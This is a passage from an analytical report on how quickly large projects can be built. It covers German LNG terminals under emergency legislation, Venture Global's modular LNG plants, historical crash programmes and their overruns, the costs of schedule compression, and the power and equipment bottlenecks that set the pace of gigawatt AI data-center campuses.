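It is hard to say how much time the Act saved at Wilhelmshaven. Crews drove the first pile 19 days before the Act's date, so they must have started under the older rules. The port authority and Uniper, the energy company that built and runs the terminal, had already studied the site's feasibility. But the Act covered approvals already in progress, and it probably helped the pipeline most, because work on it began only in August. An OGE board member said the partners had done in ten months what would normally take years. He had a reason to praise the project, but skipping even one environmental assessment could explain much of the difference.

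### Slower projects and lawsuits

Plans for a terminal at Mukran, a port on the Baltic island of Rügen, met much stronger opposition. The government wanted to move a floating terminal there from Lubmin, on the mainland, and parliament added Mukran to the Act in July 2023. The state authority approved the terminal nine months later, on 9 April 2024, according to Chambers. Even with the shortened procedures, this was almost as long as the whole Wilhelmshaven project took.

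The nearby municipality of Binz asked the Federal Administrative Court to halt the project, and environmental groups sued over its pipeline. By then Germany had got through two winters without Russian pipeline gas, so opponents had reason to ask whether the emergency was over. In a legal opinion on the website of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, Ziehm (2023) argued that much of the Act broke European law and warned that early starts could leave illegal structures in place before anyone had properly assessed them.

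The court rejected the challenges. In the pipeline case, it held that parliament's finding of an urgent need was largely binding on judges, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *DUH/NABU v. Germany (Lawsuits against Binz LNG pipeline (Rügen))*. The Act therefore shortened the lawsuits in another way, by leaving judges less to decide. It also let the emergency rules continue after the worst of the shortage had passed.

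At Brunsbüttel, the authorities provisionally seized two men's property so that crews could lay pipelines. A German court dismissed the first of the men's lawsuits in October 2023, according to Bloomberg's *German Top Court Backs Legislation Speeding Up LNG Projects* (2023). The energy company RWE had expected to finish construction there in January 2023, so even a ruling in the men's favor might have come too late to prevent the work.

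The terminal at Stade, near Hamburg, could not use the main exemption because it is on land, so it needed a full environmental assessment. The court upheld its permit only on 27 March 2025, according to Redeker's *Stade LNG terminal* (2025). The floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven had been supplying gas for 27 months by then. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a permanent terminal is a bigger job and Germany needed the floating ones first.

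### Factory-built trains in Louisiana

A traditional export terminal has two or three very large liquefaction trains, which crews assemble mostly on site. Venture Global uses many small ones, with 18 at its first terminal, Calcasieu Pass, and 36 at its second, Plaquemines. The equipment company Baker Hughes builds these trains in Italy and ships them fully assembled, so site crews can prepare foundations and pipes while the trains are being built.

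Each train at Calcasieu Pass has a guaranteed capacity of a little over half a million tonnes a year. The company can start one while crews install the next, and a fault in one train affects only a small part of the output.

| Terminal | Investment decision | First LNG | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcasieu Pass | August 2019 | January 2022 (29 months) | April 2025 (68 months) |
| Plaquemines, first phase | May 2022 | December 2024 (30 months) | October 2026 (53 months) |

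Other terminals have taken four to five years on average from the investment decision to first LNG, according to Argus Media (2025). Cheniere's Sabine Pass, a conventional terminal also in Louisiana, took about three and a half years from its decision in 2012 to its first cargo in February 2016. It already had tanks and berths from an earlier import terminal. Venture Global built on empty sites and still reached first LNG about a year faster than Sabine Pass at two terminals.

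These times start at a later stage of the project than the decision to build in most of the other cases. Venture Global's *Form 10-K* (2026) defines a final investment decision as one made after the company has all the necessary permits and financing. The 29 and 30 months therefore leave out years of design and approvals, and possibly some early manufacturing.

Even with modules, the terminals required a lot of work on site. By the end of 2025 workers had spent 28.1 million hours on Calcasieu Pass and 90.6 million on Plaquemines, which has twice the guaranteed capacity. That is 2.8 million hours per million tonnes of yearly capacity at Calcasieu Pass and 4.5 million at Plaquemines. The gap is smaller when calculated from the higher output the company expects in practice, but Plaquemines still took more hours per tonne. Venture Global describes its method as "design one, build many". Repetition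 let it build a much larger plant in about the same time, but apparently did not reduce the labor needed per tonne.

### The power stations ran late

Plaquemines is close to Abilene in electrical size. It has 1,240 MW of generating capacity in two 620 MW combined-cycle power stations, each with five gas turbines and two steam turbines. The liquefaction trains need this power because electric motors drive them.

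Both sites had trouble with power. At Calcasieu Pass, the boilers that recover heat from the gas turbines' exhaust leaked after their manufacturer changed how it made them. At Plaquemines, the power stations fell so far behind that Venture Global brought in 400 MW of temporary generation. This let the company start and test trains, and sell their output, while crews finished the permanent stations. Portsmouth had similarly used power from existing utilities until its permanent supply was ready, and Japan used emergency turbines after its earthquake.

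All 36 trains at Plaquemines could produce LNG by the end of 2025, 43 months after the first investment decision. If its full 1,240 MW of generating capacity had also been ready by then, the site would have added about 0.9 MW a day. That is an upper limit because the permanent power stations were unfinished, yet it is well below the 1.6 MW a day planned for Abilene. However, the crews at Plaquemines also had to build power stations, storage tanks and tanker berths.

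When liquefaction trains were built in factories, the less standardized parts of the project determined how long it took. An AI developer that orders finished data-hall modules could run into the same problem if the modules arrive before the site has power.

### When is a terminal finished?

Calcasieu Pass exported its first cargo on 1 March 2022, within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when gas prices were very high. Venture Global had promised most of the terminal's output to long-term customers at much lower prices, but those contracts began only when the terminal entered commercial operation. Until then, the company could sell each cargo to the highest bidder, and it did so for three years.

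New terminals usually sell test cargoes for a few months, according to Argus Media. Shell, BP and other customers accused Venture Global of delaying the official start of operations to profit from high prices. They argued that a terminal shipping so many cargoes was clearly already operating.

Venture Global replied that the contracts required the whole terminal to be complete and tested. It had planned to start commercial operation in 2022 and blamed the delay on two hurricanes, the Covid-19 pandemic and the faulty boilers, according to a company announcement. The company also said that 18 small trains take longer to test than two or three large ones.

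| Ruling | Customer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Shell | Venture Global |
| October 2025 | BP | BP |
| January 2026 | Repsol | Venture Global |
| October 2026 | Galp | Galp |

After the Shell ruling, Venture Global's chief executive, Mike Sabel, said the contracts were all similar and the company would probably win the other cases, according to Argus Media. It lost two of the next three cases. BP's tribunal found that the company had failed to act as a "Reasonable and Prudent Operator", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG* (2025). Repsol's tribunal found that Venture Global had met the same standard, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The latest ruling, for the Portuguese company Galp, again found that Venture Global had breached its contract by delaying the official start, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal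 Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026).

BP alone has sought more than $1 billion, and in November 2025 the remaining claims, including BP's, totaled $4.8 billion to $5.5 billion, according to MarketBeat (2025). The contracts may limit what the other customers can collect to about $765 million.

The boilers did leak, but the company also had a financial reason not to hurry. The project officially started on 15 April 2025, the last day before certain investors could have taken control of it under its financing agreement. That deadline may have led the company to finish the repairs, or just to declare them finished.

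The official dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast Venture Global builds. Calcasieu Pass took 68 months by those dates, longer than many conventional terminals would have needed for construction and a few months of testing, but measured to its first LNG, it was among the fastest ever built. For Plaquemines, the best measure of the time to full output is probably the 43 months until every train could run. AI companies tend to have the opposite incentive, because announcing that a campus is open impresses investors and customers.

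Plaquemines had a shorter test period, at 22 months, but it was also profitable. *Venture Global Begins Supplying Plaquemines Customers Under Long-Term LNG Contracts* (Williams, 2026) reports that when the first phase entered commercial operation on 31 October 2026, conflict in the Middle East had pushed European and Asian gas prices above $30 per million British thermal units, far above the contract prices.

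### CP2 and power for data centers

Venture Global is building its third terminal, CP2, next to Calcasieu Pass. It made the investment decision on 28 July 2025 and plans to start up the terminal in July 2027 (Blum, 2026, *Venture Global plans to become the world's largest gas exporter*). That would be 24 months from decision to start-up, five or six fewer than at its first two terminals.

Some of the improvement may come from measuring time from the investment decision, because crews had already started work on the site by then. The company had also manufactured many of the parts for the second phase before deciding to build it. But CP2 uses the same kind of trains, and its managers have now installed 54 of them elsewhere, so a real gain of a few months is plausible. The first phase is not due to start officially until late 2029, more than two years after first LNG.

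CP2 also went ahead during a lawsuit. Environmental groups and commercial fishermen challenged the federal approval, and an appeals court did not reject their case until August 2026, 13 months after the investment decision (Farah 2026, *DC Circuit upholds FERC approval of Louisiana LNG terminal*). The United States had no law like Germany's Act, so the company risked losing in court with the terminal half built.

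Venture Global now wants to sell power to data centers on its spare land, without connecting them to the public grid. Sabel told Blum that the company plans to offer 5 GW by 2031 and 10 GW by 2034. It has agreements to buy turbines and transformers, which many AI developers lack. But 5 GW would take eight power stations of the size it uses at its terminals, and those power stations have given it more trouble than any other part of its plants.

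## What the fast projects had in common, and what they cost

Hanford's builders had priority for scarce goods, and the Army took the land for them. Venture Global had no such priority and no law excusing it from environmental review, yet it produced its first LNG about a year faster than Sabine Pass did. Comparing projects this different helps to show which advantages a fast project needs.

The table compares twelve cases. In the last seven columns, Y means yes, P partly, N no, and ? unclear. A dash means the column doesn't apply, mainly because modern environmental reviews did not exist before about 1970.

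- **Priority:** the government put the project ahead of other buyers.
- **Open budget:** the customer would pay whatever the work cost.
- **Overlap:** construction started before the design was finished.
- **Repeats:** the builders used many identical units or copied earlier equipment.
- **Supply:** the plant used energy that was already available or, for a power station, a site with existing fuel or grid connections.
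- **Land:** the government took the site from its owners.
- **Waiver:** officials skipped or relaxed a review.

| Project | MW | Clock | Months | Peak workers | Priority | Open budget | Overlap | Repeats | Supply | Land | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 power house, 1943–44 | 238 produced | Ground-breaking to eight large generators | 18 | ? | Y | Y | Y | P | N | Y | – |
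| Hanford B Reactor, 1942–45 | 250 produced, as heat | DuPont's acceptance to full output | 26 | 45,090 (whole site) | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | – |
| S-50, 1944 | ? | Ground-breaking to first output | 4 | ? | Y | Y | ? | Y | Y | Y | – |
| Portsmouth, 1952–56 | 1,800 used | Ground-breaking to full operation | 40 | 22,500 | Y | N | P | Y | P | ? | – |
| French CP1 reactors, 1974–85 | 900 produced by each | Construction start to grid | 65 | ? | N | ? | N | Y | ? | ? | ? |
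| First two Chiba turbines, 2011 | 668 produced | Earthquake to operation | 6 | ? | ? | ? | N | Y | Y | N | Y |
| Egypt, 2015–18 | 14,400 produced | Contract to completion | 37 | Over 20,000 in total | N | ? | ? | Y | ? | ? | ? |
| South Australia, 2017 | 276 produced | Announcement to commissioning | 3½ | ? | N | ? | N | Y | Y | N | ? |
| Tesla Shanghai, 2018–19 | Far under 1,000 used | Agreement to first cars | 18 | ? | ? | N | Y | Y | ? | ? | P |
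| Qinghai solar plant, 2019–20 | 2,200 produced | Construction | Under 12 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Y | N | ? | ? |
| Wilhelmshaven, 2022 | Little used | Announcement to first gas | 10 | About 1,000 in total | N | ? | ? | P | P | N | Y |
| Plaquemines, 2022–25 | 1,240 produced and used | Investment decision to all trains running | 43 | ? | N | N | ? | Y | N | ? | N |

Repetition is the only advantage that appears, at least partly, in every row. This is weak evidence by itself, since most large plants contain many identical machines. In all twelve projects, a government or a large company also accepted the financial risk early on, but only the wartime projects clearly had an open budget. Portsmouth cost much less than Congress had allowed for it.

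The three projects that took six months or less all used existing energy supplies or connections. The clearest examples of design overlapping with construction are the Manhattan Project plants, whose technology was new, and Tesla's factory. South Australia bought finished machines, so it had little design work left to overlap.

### Less waiting or faster work

Most of these advantages reduce waiting. Priority shortens the wait for equipment, and an open budget shortens negotiations. Seized land, waived reviews and existing power remove delays before work can start or the plant can run. Overlap lets crews start a task earlier but doesn't shorten the task.

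Repetition can speed up construction, especially when it moves work into a factory, as it did for Egypt's gas turbines. In France it let EDF build dozens of reactors at once, though it didn't make each one quicker to build.

Construction crews have not become much faster either. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites an estimate that output per hour in American construction grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing. Building 100 square feet of housing took about 85 hours of labor in 1962 and takes about 86.5 now. Houses have changed since then and are a poor guide to industrial plants, but other measures of construction productivity also show little improvement. Potter also warns that factory-built sections need extra structure to survive transport and extra connections on site, which can cancel much of the saving.

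A modern builder would therefore be unwise to assume its crews will finish a given task much faster than Kiewit's did in 1954. It is more likely to save time by removing waits and buying more of the plant ready-made.

### The projects that came too late

The table has a serious bias, because people remember these projects partly for their speed. Suppose governments give 100 urgent projects priority and an open budget, and ten of them finish quickly and become famous. A historian who studies only those ten will find that every fast project had both advantages, but will miss the 90 others that had the same advantages and were slow or failed.

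One way to test for this is to look at rushed projects that had many of the same advantages and still went badly, such as the Hog Island shipyard near Philadelphia. In September 1917, five months after the United States entered the First World War, the government hired a company to build and run what would be the largest shipyard in the world.

| Date | Stage | Time since the contract |
|---|---|---|
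| 13 September 1917 | Contract for 50 cargo ships | – |
| 12 February 1918 | Crews lay the first keel | 5 months |
| 5 August 1918 | First launch | Almost 11 months |
| 11 November 1918 | Armistice | Almost 14 months |
| 3 December 1918 | First ship delivered | Almost 15 months |

The builders laid a keel within five months, on a site that would have 50 shipways, which was as impressive as most of the results in the table of fast projects. But they had promised all 50 ships by mid-December 1918 and had launched only 12 by the end of the year. The yard built 122 ships before it closed in 1921, and none of them served in the war, according to the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Aerial view of shipways at Hog Island* (1918). The original estimate was $1.1 million a ship, or $55 million for the first 50 before fees.

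The yard got faster with practice. The first ship took 1,160,000 hours of labor, the second 601,000 and the third 400,000, according to IMarEST's *Hog Islanders*. Part of the improvement came from finishing the yard, which was still under construction when work on the first ship began.

Hog Island's worst delay may have come before the government signed the contract. If it had signed in April 1917 and the builders had worked at the same pace, the first ship would have been ready around the end of June 1918, more than four months before the Armistice. Most of the 50 ships would still have been finished too late for the war.

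The Canol project of 1942–44 was poorly conceived and finished late. The US Army wanted a secure supply of oil for Alaska and northwestern Canada, so it built a pipeline about 1,000 km long from Norman Wells, near the Arctic, to a new refinery at Whitehorse. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service, expected it to start operating in summer 1943, but it started in April 1944, according to Invention & Technology's *Pipe Dream*. Coates reports in *Canol Pipeline* that the project cost more than five times its $24 million estimate and that the Army abandoned it in March 1945. He says it operated for 13 months, but April 1944 to March 1945 is only about 11.

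In that time, the refinery processed 975,764 barrels of oil, or roughly 2,900 a day, close to its planned 3,000. Although Coates describes shoddy workmanship, the project eventually did nearly what its designers intended. But the Army needed very little oil there. A year's output was no more than ten tankers could carry, according to Time's *End of Canol*. The Army ultimately spent $134 million on construction, or about $137 for each barrel processed.

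Delivering the fuel by sea would have required some construction too. The Petroleum Administration for War (1943) estimated that tanks to store 500,000 barrels would cost $1.55 million, excluding shipping. When the Army chose the pipeline in 1942, tankers were scarce and Japan threatened the Pacific route, so the choice was more reasonable than it looks now. Still, investigators for the Truman Committee (1944), a Senate inquiry into war spending, complained with good reason that the Army had wasted weeks and then rushed into the project "without considering the problems and alternatives involved".

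Hog Island and Canol both had government money. Hog Island also had identical ships and an early start on building them, and Canol had the support of a powerful general. These advantages can speed up a project, but they don't guarantee that it will be useful or finish while it is still needed. Oak Ridge was lucky with its timing. If its uranium had come six months later, the war might have ended first, and the project might now be a famous example of waste.

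### How late ordinary projects run

A larger sample that includes unremarkable projects gives a better base rate. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has spent decades collecting such a sample. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compared the actual durations of energy projects with their planners' estimates, counting from the decision to build to the start of commercial operation.

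| Type | Projects | Mean schedule overrun | Share that finished late | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 39 | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| Transmission | 50 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Wind | 53 | 22% | 64% | 13% |
| Coal, gas, oil and diesel | 124 | 36% | 76% | 31% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42–44% | 80% | 96% |
| Nuclear | 191 | 65% | 93% | 122% |

A gas power station planned to take 30 months would take about 41 with the average overrun for its type. Averages can mislead because a few very late projects raise them. The median dam ran 27 percent over schedule, while the worst took five times as long as planned. Overruns also reflect the accuracy of the forecast more than the speed of construction, since a slow project with a cautious schedule can finish on time.

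Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects do best when they are fast and modular, and they blame most overruns on optimism and political pressure. Solar farms and transmission lines are built from the same few parts repeated many times, so their good record supports the idea that repetition helps. But they are also simpler than reactors, which could explain much of the difference in their records.

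The sample has prompted a bitter argument. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argued that an early study of 258 transport projects offered a false choice between error and lying as the cause of cost overruns. They also argued that the sample was too small to be representative, and that measuring overruns against the budget at the decision to build could exaggerate them.

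In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues agreed that their sample was probably unrepresentative, because it consisted of every project with reliable data. But they said this made overruns look smaller than they were, because well-run projects tend to keep better records and managers of bad ones have reason to hide theirs. They also defended the early budget as the right baseline for judging whether decision-makers had good information.

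Their argument about the direction of the bias is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the database, which now covers more than 16,000 projects, is not openly accessible and mixes primary and secondary sources. If the secondary sources include many press reports or official inquiries, they could skew the sample toward troubled projects. Välilä's main objection is that a project can miss its forecasts and still be worth building.

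Researchers at Boston University found a similar pattern in 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The projects cost 40 percent more than planned on average and finished almost two years late, according to a summary by AEA. Solar and transmission again had the best records, and nuclear plants went 102.5 percent over budget on average, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*. The two datasets may share some projects, but the ranking seems fairly reliable.

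### What it costs to compress a schedule

A contractor that needs to finish sooner can run longer shifts, put more people on the site or add a second shift. Each makes an hour of work less productive. Longer shifts tire people, crowded crews get in one another's way, and a second shift loses time on handovers.

Hanna (2004) estimated these losses in *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity*, using a survey of sheet-metal contractors, whose work includes installing ventilation ducts. On a job in Minnesota, heavy overtime led to the loss of 13.1 percent of the hours worked during the overtime period. The loss was 14.65 percent from overcrowding on a job in St. Louis and 8 percent from a second shift in Oregon.

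As an example, take a job that needs 100,000 hours of labor. A crew of 50 working 40 hours a week would finish in 50 weeks. If they work 50 hours a week instead:

1. The crew works 2,500 hours a week, but a 13.1 percent loss leaves the equivalent of about 2,170 normal hours.
2. Dividing 100,000 by 2,170 gives about 46 weeks.
3. At time and a half for overtime, each worker earns 55 hours' pay a week, so the total wage bill rises by about 27 percent.

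The other two methods save far more time if the contractor can find another 50 workers.

| Plan | Workers | Weeks | Wage bill (normal = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 50-hour week | 50 | 46 | 127 |
| Double the crew on one shift | 100 | 29 | 117 |
| Add a second shift of equal size | 100 | 27 | 109, before any shift premium |

These figures are only illustrative. Hanna wrote for contractors who use such estimates to claim money from their customers. The jobs took tens of thousands of hours, whereas a gigawatt campus could take tens of millions. The example also assumes that materials arrive fast enough for the larger crews. At Hanford, Nichols estimated that each further month saved would take more extra workers than the last.

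Hanna counts a trade as overcrowded when its peak workforce is more than 1.6 times its average. The ratio was 2.24 in St. Louis and about the same across all trades at Portsmouth. Portsmouth's contractors may therefore have lost some productivity to crowding, though any large site has fewer workers at the start and end.

Compressing the schedule can also lead to rework, as it did at Hanford's waste plant, and can mean paying for more than one approach. If two untested methods each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, trying both raises the chance of success to 75 percent but roughly doubles the cost. The Manhattan Project accepted that extra cost when it built Y-12 alongside K-25. Doing so makes sense only when failure or delay would be very expensive.

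Many ordinary projects, however, could save both time and money. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects and estimated that finishing one month sooner would have cut a project's costs by $6.3 million on average. About 88 percent of the projects could have cut costs by going faster, because a slow project pays longer for supervisors, rented equipment and other overheads.

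California highway contractors could also work faster than they usually did. When the state rewarded them for finishing early, they took 30 to 40 percent less time than on similar contracts without the reward, according to *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*. The benefit to commuters was greater than the extra cost to the state.

These findings are compatible with Hanna's. A project has a cheapest pace, and going slower or faster costs more. Many commercial projects seem to run slower than that, while crash programs run much faster. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* examined 20 factories that companies set up abroad using American technology, and found that speeding up cost more on large projects and on those with technology new to commercial use. A gigawatt campus is large, so its owner should expect to pay a lot for the last few months it saves, even if the technology is familiar.

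### The queue problem

Giving one project priority with suppliers also delays other buyers. Suppose a factory makes ten transformers a month and has 60 on order, each for a different buyer. The last buyer gets its transformer in the sixth month. If the government moves that buyer to the front of the queue, that buyer gets its transformer five months sooner, but five others each wait a month longer.

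A large customer delays others more. If a campus needs the last 20 of the 60 transformers and moves to the front of the queue, it gets them four months sooner, while the other 40 each arrive two months later. The total waiting time is unchanged in both cases. Priority can still be worthwhile if the favored project matters more than those it delays, but giving it to all 60 orders would help nobody. American officials found this out in 1941, after they had rated almost every military order A-1.

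The usual answer is for a government to guarantee orders, so that suppliers will risk expanding and the queue will move faster for everyone. This has worked, but it took time. American aircraft makers, helped by British and French orders, expanded their floor space 2.7-fold in the two years to January 1941. American aluminum capacity peaked in 1943, about two years after planners saw the need for more. The French reactor manufacturer Framatome had opened its new component factories by 1975, about two years after the oil shock, though it may have planned them earlier.

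These cases suggest that guaranteed orders take about two years to raise supply substantially. A company that starts a two-year campus on the day the government guarantees orders would probably still have to buy most of its equipment from existing factories. Campuses that start a year or two later would benefit much more. Until supply rises, the government would have to decide which projects get equipment first.

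Suppliers also need to believe that the guarantee will outlast the emergency. American machine tool makers doubted this in 1940, so the Defense Plant Corporation paid them partly in advance. A government that makes such promises may pay for capacity it no longer wants. After Hog Island delivered its last ship, its owners closed and demolished the yard.

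## Where an AI campus spends its time today

By December 2026, three AI campuses had probably passed 1 GW of total power, 15 to 29 months after crews started clearing the land. Amazon built one at New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 2 in Memphis, and Crusoe built Abilene for OpenAI. Campuses this large are still rare. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks average about 200 MW each.

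### Months to the first gigawatt

The dates below come from Epoch AI's pages on individual sites: *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*.

| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | Months to first operation | Months from there to 1 GW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
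| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 7½ | 8 | 15½ |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16½ | 9 | 25½ |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 13 | 29 |
| Madison, Mississippi | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20½ | Not planned | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not reached | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | Not reached | – |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | Not reached | – |

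The 1 GW dates are for total power, including cooling and other overheads. New Carlisle had 910 MW of computing equipment in March 2026, or 1,092 MW in total at Epoch AI's 1.2 ratio of total to computing power. Colossus 2 had 946 MW in June, or about 1,320 MW in total at a ratio of 1.4. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW, so the campus passes 1 GW with its seventh building.

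Colossus 2 is the most certain of the three to have reached 1 GW. Its computing equipment has since reached an estimated 1,246 MW, and the site would still be above 1 GW if that estimate were 1.4 times too high. The same error would put New Carlisle at only about 890 MW. At Abilene, the date is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred the November opening of the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took.

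All of these campuses were later than expected. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five would pass 1 GW by July 2026. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus still had not reached 1 GW by December. Crusoe had planned to take two years at Abilene, so the project overran its schedule by about 20 percent, less than the 36 percent average for fossil-fuel power stations in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample.

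The median time from land clearing to 1 GW is 2 to 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, but this counts only finished campuses and so leaves out slow ones still being built. Meta's Prometheus campus has taken more than four and a half years so far, although Meta probably wasn't planning a gigawatt AI campus when it started the first two buildings. Based on the median, the Milam campus in Texas would reach 1 GW in January 2028, but Epoch AI forecast the end of 2028 because it considers delays more likely than speedups.

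Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis cluster, took only 122 days because the company installed the chips in a closed Electrolux appliance factory, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Epoch AI puts the cluster's computing equipment at 35 MW in August 2024 and 139 MW that September, far below a gigawatt. Colossus 2 also started beside an existing building, which probably explains part of its lead over the other two gigawatt campuses.

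### How far to trust the dates

Epoch AI can usually get a low-resolution satellite image of a site every three days, weather permitting, but sharp images come much less often, so capacity seems to rise in jumps. Colossus 2's total capacity went from roughly 690 MW in April 2026 to 1,320 MW in June. It could have passed 1 GW at any time in between, so its actual time to 1 GW might be 14 months.

It is harder to see when a data center opens than when its site is cleared. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that Abilene was running at 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW of total power and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

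In August 2026, a drone filmed six of Meta's buildings at Prometheus in infrared, and four had hot roof vents. About 69 percent of the turbine capacity at the power station next door was running, which is close to the two-thirds of those buildings that had hot vents.

The choice of starting date matters more than any of these errors. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw crews clearing land there in February 2024 and dates the same seven buildings to June 2025, 16½ months later.

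### From bare land to a running building

Abilene's first building took 16 months, with about six spent on the shell, six on the equipment and three on the chips. Crews started clearing the site at the end of May 2024 and finished the shell in December, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. By late June 2025 the chillers were in place and Oracle was delivering the first racks. The building was fully running in late September.

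The next table adds the work done elsewhere on the site or before clearing. The durations are examples from individual campuses, so they don't add up to a single schedule.

| Stage | Time | Example | What runs alongside it | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 8 months or more | Atlanta, from public announcement to clearing | Design, equipment orders | Yes, counting from the decision |
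| Clearing and shell | 6 months | Abilene's first building | Power, equipment orders | Yes, for the first building |
| On-site gas power | 13 months | Abilene, from turbine order to 360 MW | Buildings, cooling | Often |
| Large grid connection | 20 to 26 months | Abilene, from clearing to a finished 1 GW substation | Buildings, gas turbines | Yes, for the later buildings |
| Transformers and circuit breakers | Up to 3 years | US lead times in 2025 | Everything | Yes, if ordered late |
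| Cooling and electrical work inside | 6 months | Abilene's first building | Power | Yes, for the first building |
| Chips and network | 3 months | Abilene's first building | Last interior work, testing | Yes |
| Testing and final work | 2 to 4 months | Abilene, Wisconsin and Atlanta | Chip installation | Yes |

The Atlanta figure is a minimum because the developer, QTS, must have been working on the project before announcing it. QTS announced it in August 2022 under the code name "Project Excalibur", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). QTS bought 615 acres for $154 million.

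Testing can also take months after a building looks finished. Fairwater Wisconsin's first building looked complete in late January 2026 and opened in mid-April. At Atlanta, crews appeared to have installed all of one building's mechanical equipment by February, but it didn't open until about June. Epoch AI's default of 150 days from roof to operation may therefore be optimistic. That stage took seven and a half months for one building at New Carlisle and at least eight for one at Abilene, though both opening dates are estimates.

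### Waiting for power

At Prometheus, Meta put up the buildings so quickly that they had to wait for electricity. According to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*, it used what it calls "rapid deployment structures", which are aluminum frames covered in weatherproof fabric. Crews began clearing land for five of them around June 2025. One had a roof by mid-October, four and a half months later, and all five had roofs by January 2026.

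In August 2026 the tents still had no power. Their gas plant was due to be fully running around the end of November, more than 13 months after the first roof was finished. Six more tents nearby also look complete, but their power station isn't due until the third quarter of 2028. Building those tents faster wouldn't have let Meta open them any sooner.

Cleanview reports that Meta's partner is powering the first two groups of tents with 60 small turbines and engines, rated at 400 MW in total. Maintaining so many small units costs extra, but far less than leaving chips idle. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing power. If this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each month it sits idle wastes about $430 million per gigawatt.

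Connecting the turbines seems to have been the last job at Colossus 2 as well. In early September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the turbines weren't fully connected. They were connected by mid-October, when the first cluster started. xAI had put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suspects the aim was faster approval.

A large grid connection was still under way more than a year later. On 29 November 2026 Elon Musk said that a new link to the TVA would add almost 1 GW. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the TVA had confirmed neither the size nor a date, and the last approval on record was for somewhat over 100 MW. Portsmouth, by contrast, started on grid power while its own stations were being built.

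Abilene used both. It already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and later expanded, and Crusoe added 360 MW of gas generation by January 2026. Together they could supply 560 MW, slightly less than four of the eight buildings need at their peak. The rest depended on a new 1 GW substation, which Crusoe finished between January and July 2026.

The wait for the substation limits how much time Crusoe could have saved by starting every building at once. Each building seems to take about 16 months, so all eight might have been ready in September 2025, 13 months earlier than they were. But about half would have waited four to ten months for the substation, so the campus would have reached full power three to nine months sooner, assuming Crusoe could find enough workers and Oracle enough chips.

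### The wait for turbines and transformers

A developer ordering large gas turbines now faces a much longer wait than Crusoe did. GE Vernova, one of the three big manufacturers, had 62 GW of turbine orders and reservations at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By August 2026 it had 116 GW and was scheduling deliveries for 2031. Jaffe (2026) also gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

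GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the quarter Jaffe describes and signed agreements for another 20 GW. At 3 GW a quarter, 116 GW would take almost ten years to ship, so the company must be planning to increase production sharply.

Smaller turbines have been quicker to get. Crusoe ordered ten from GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished its 360 MW of generation 13 months later. But it ordered before the backlog grew, so a new customer might have to wait longer.

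Transformers and circuit breakers are a less visible problem, with lead times of up to three years by Anthropic's estimate. GE Vernova's backlog of electrification equipment grew by $6.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If a transformer takes three years to arrive and the first building needs it 16 months after land clearing starts, the developer has to order it 20 months before clearing starts. Big developers can probably do this by ordering equipment before they have chosen a site, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with machine tools. A developer starting from nothing can't, unless it buys another customer's place in the queue or a government provides one.

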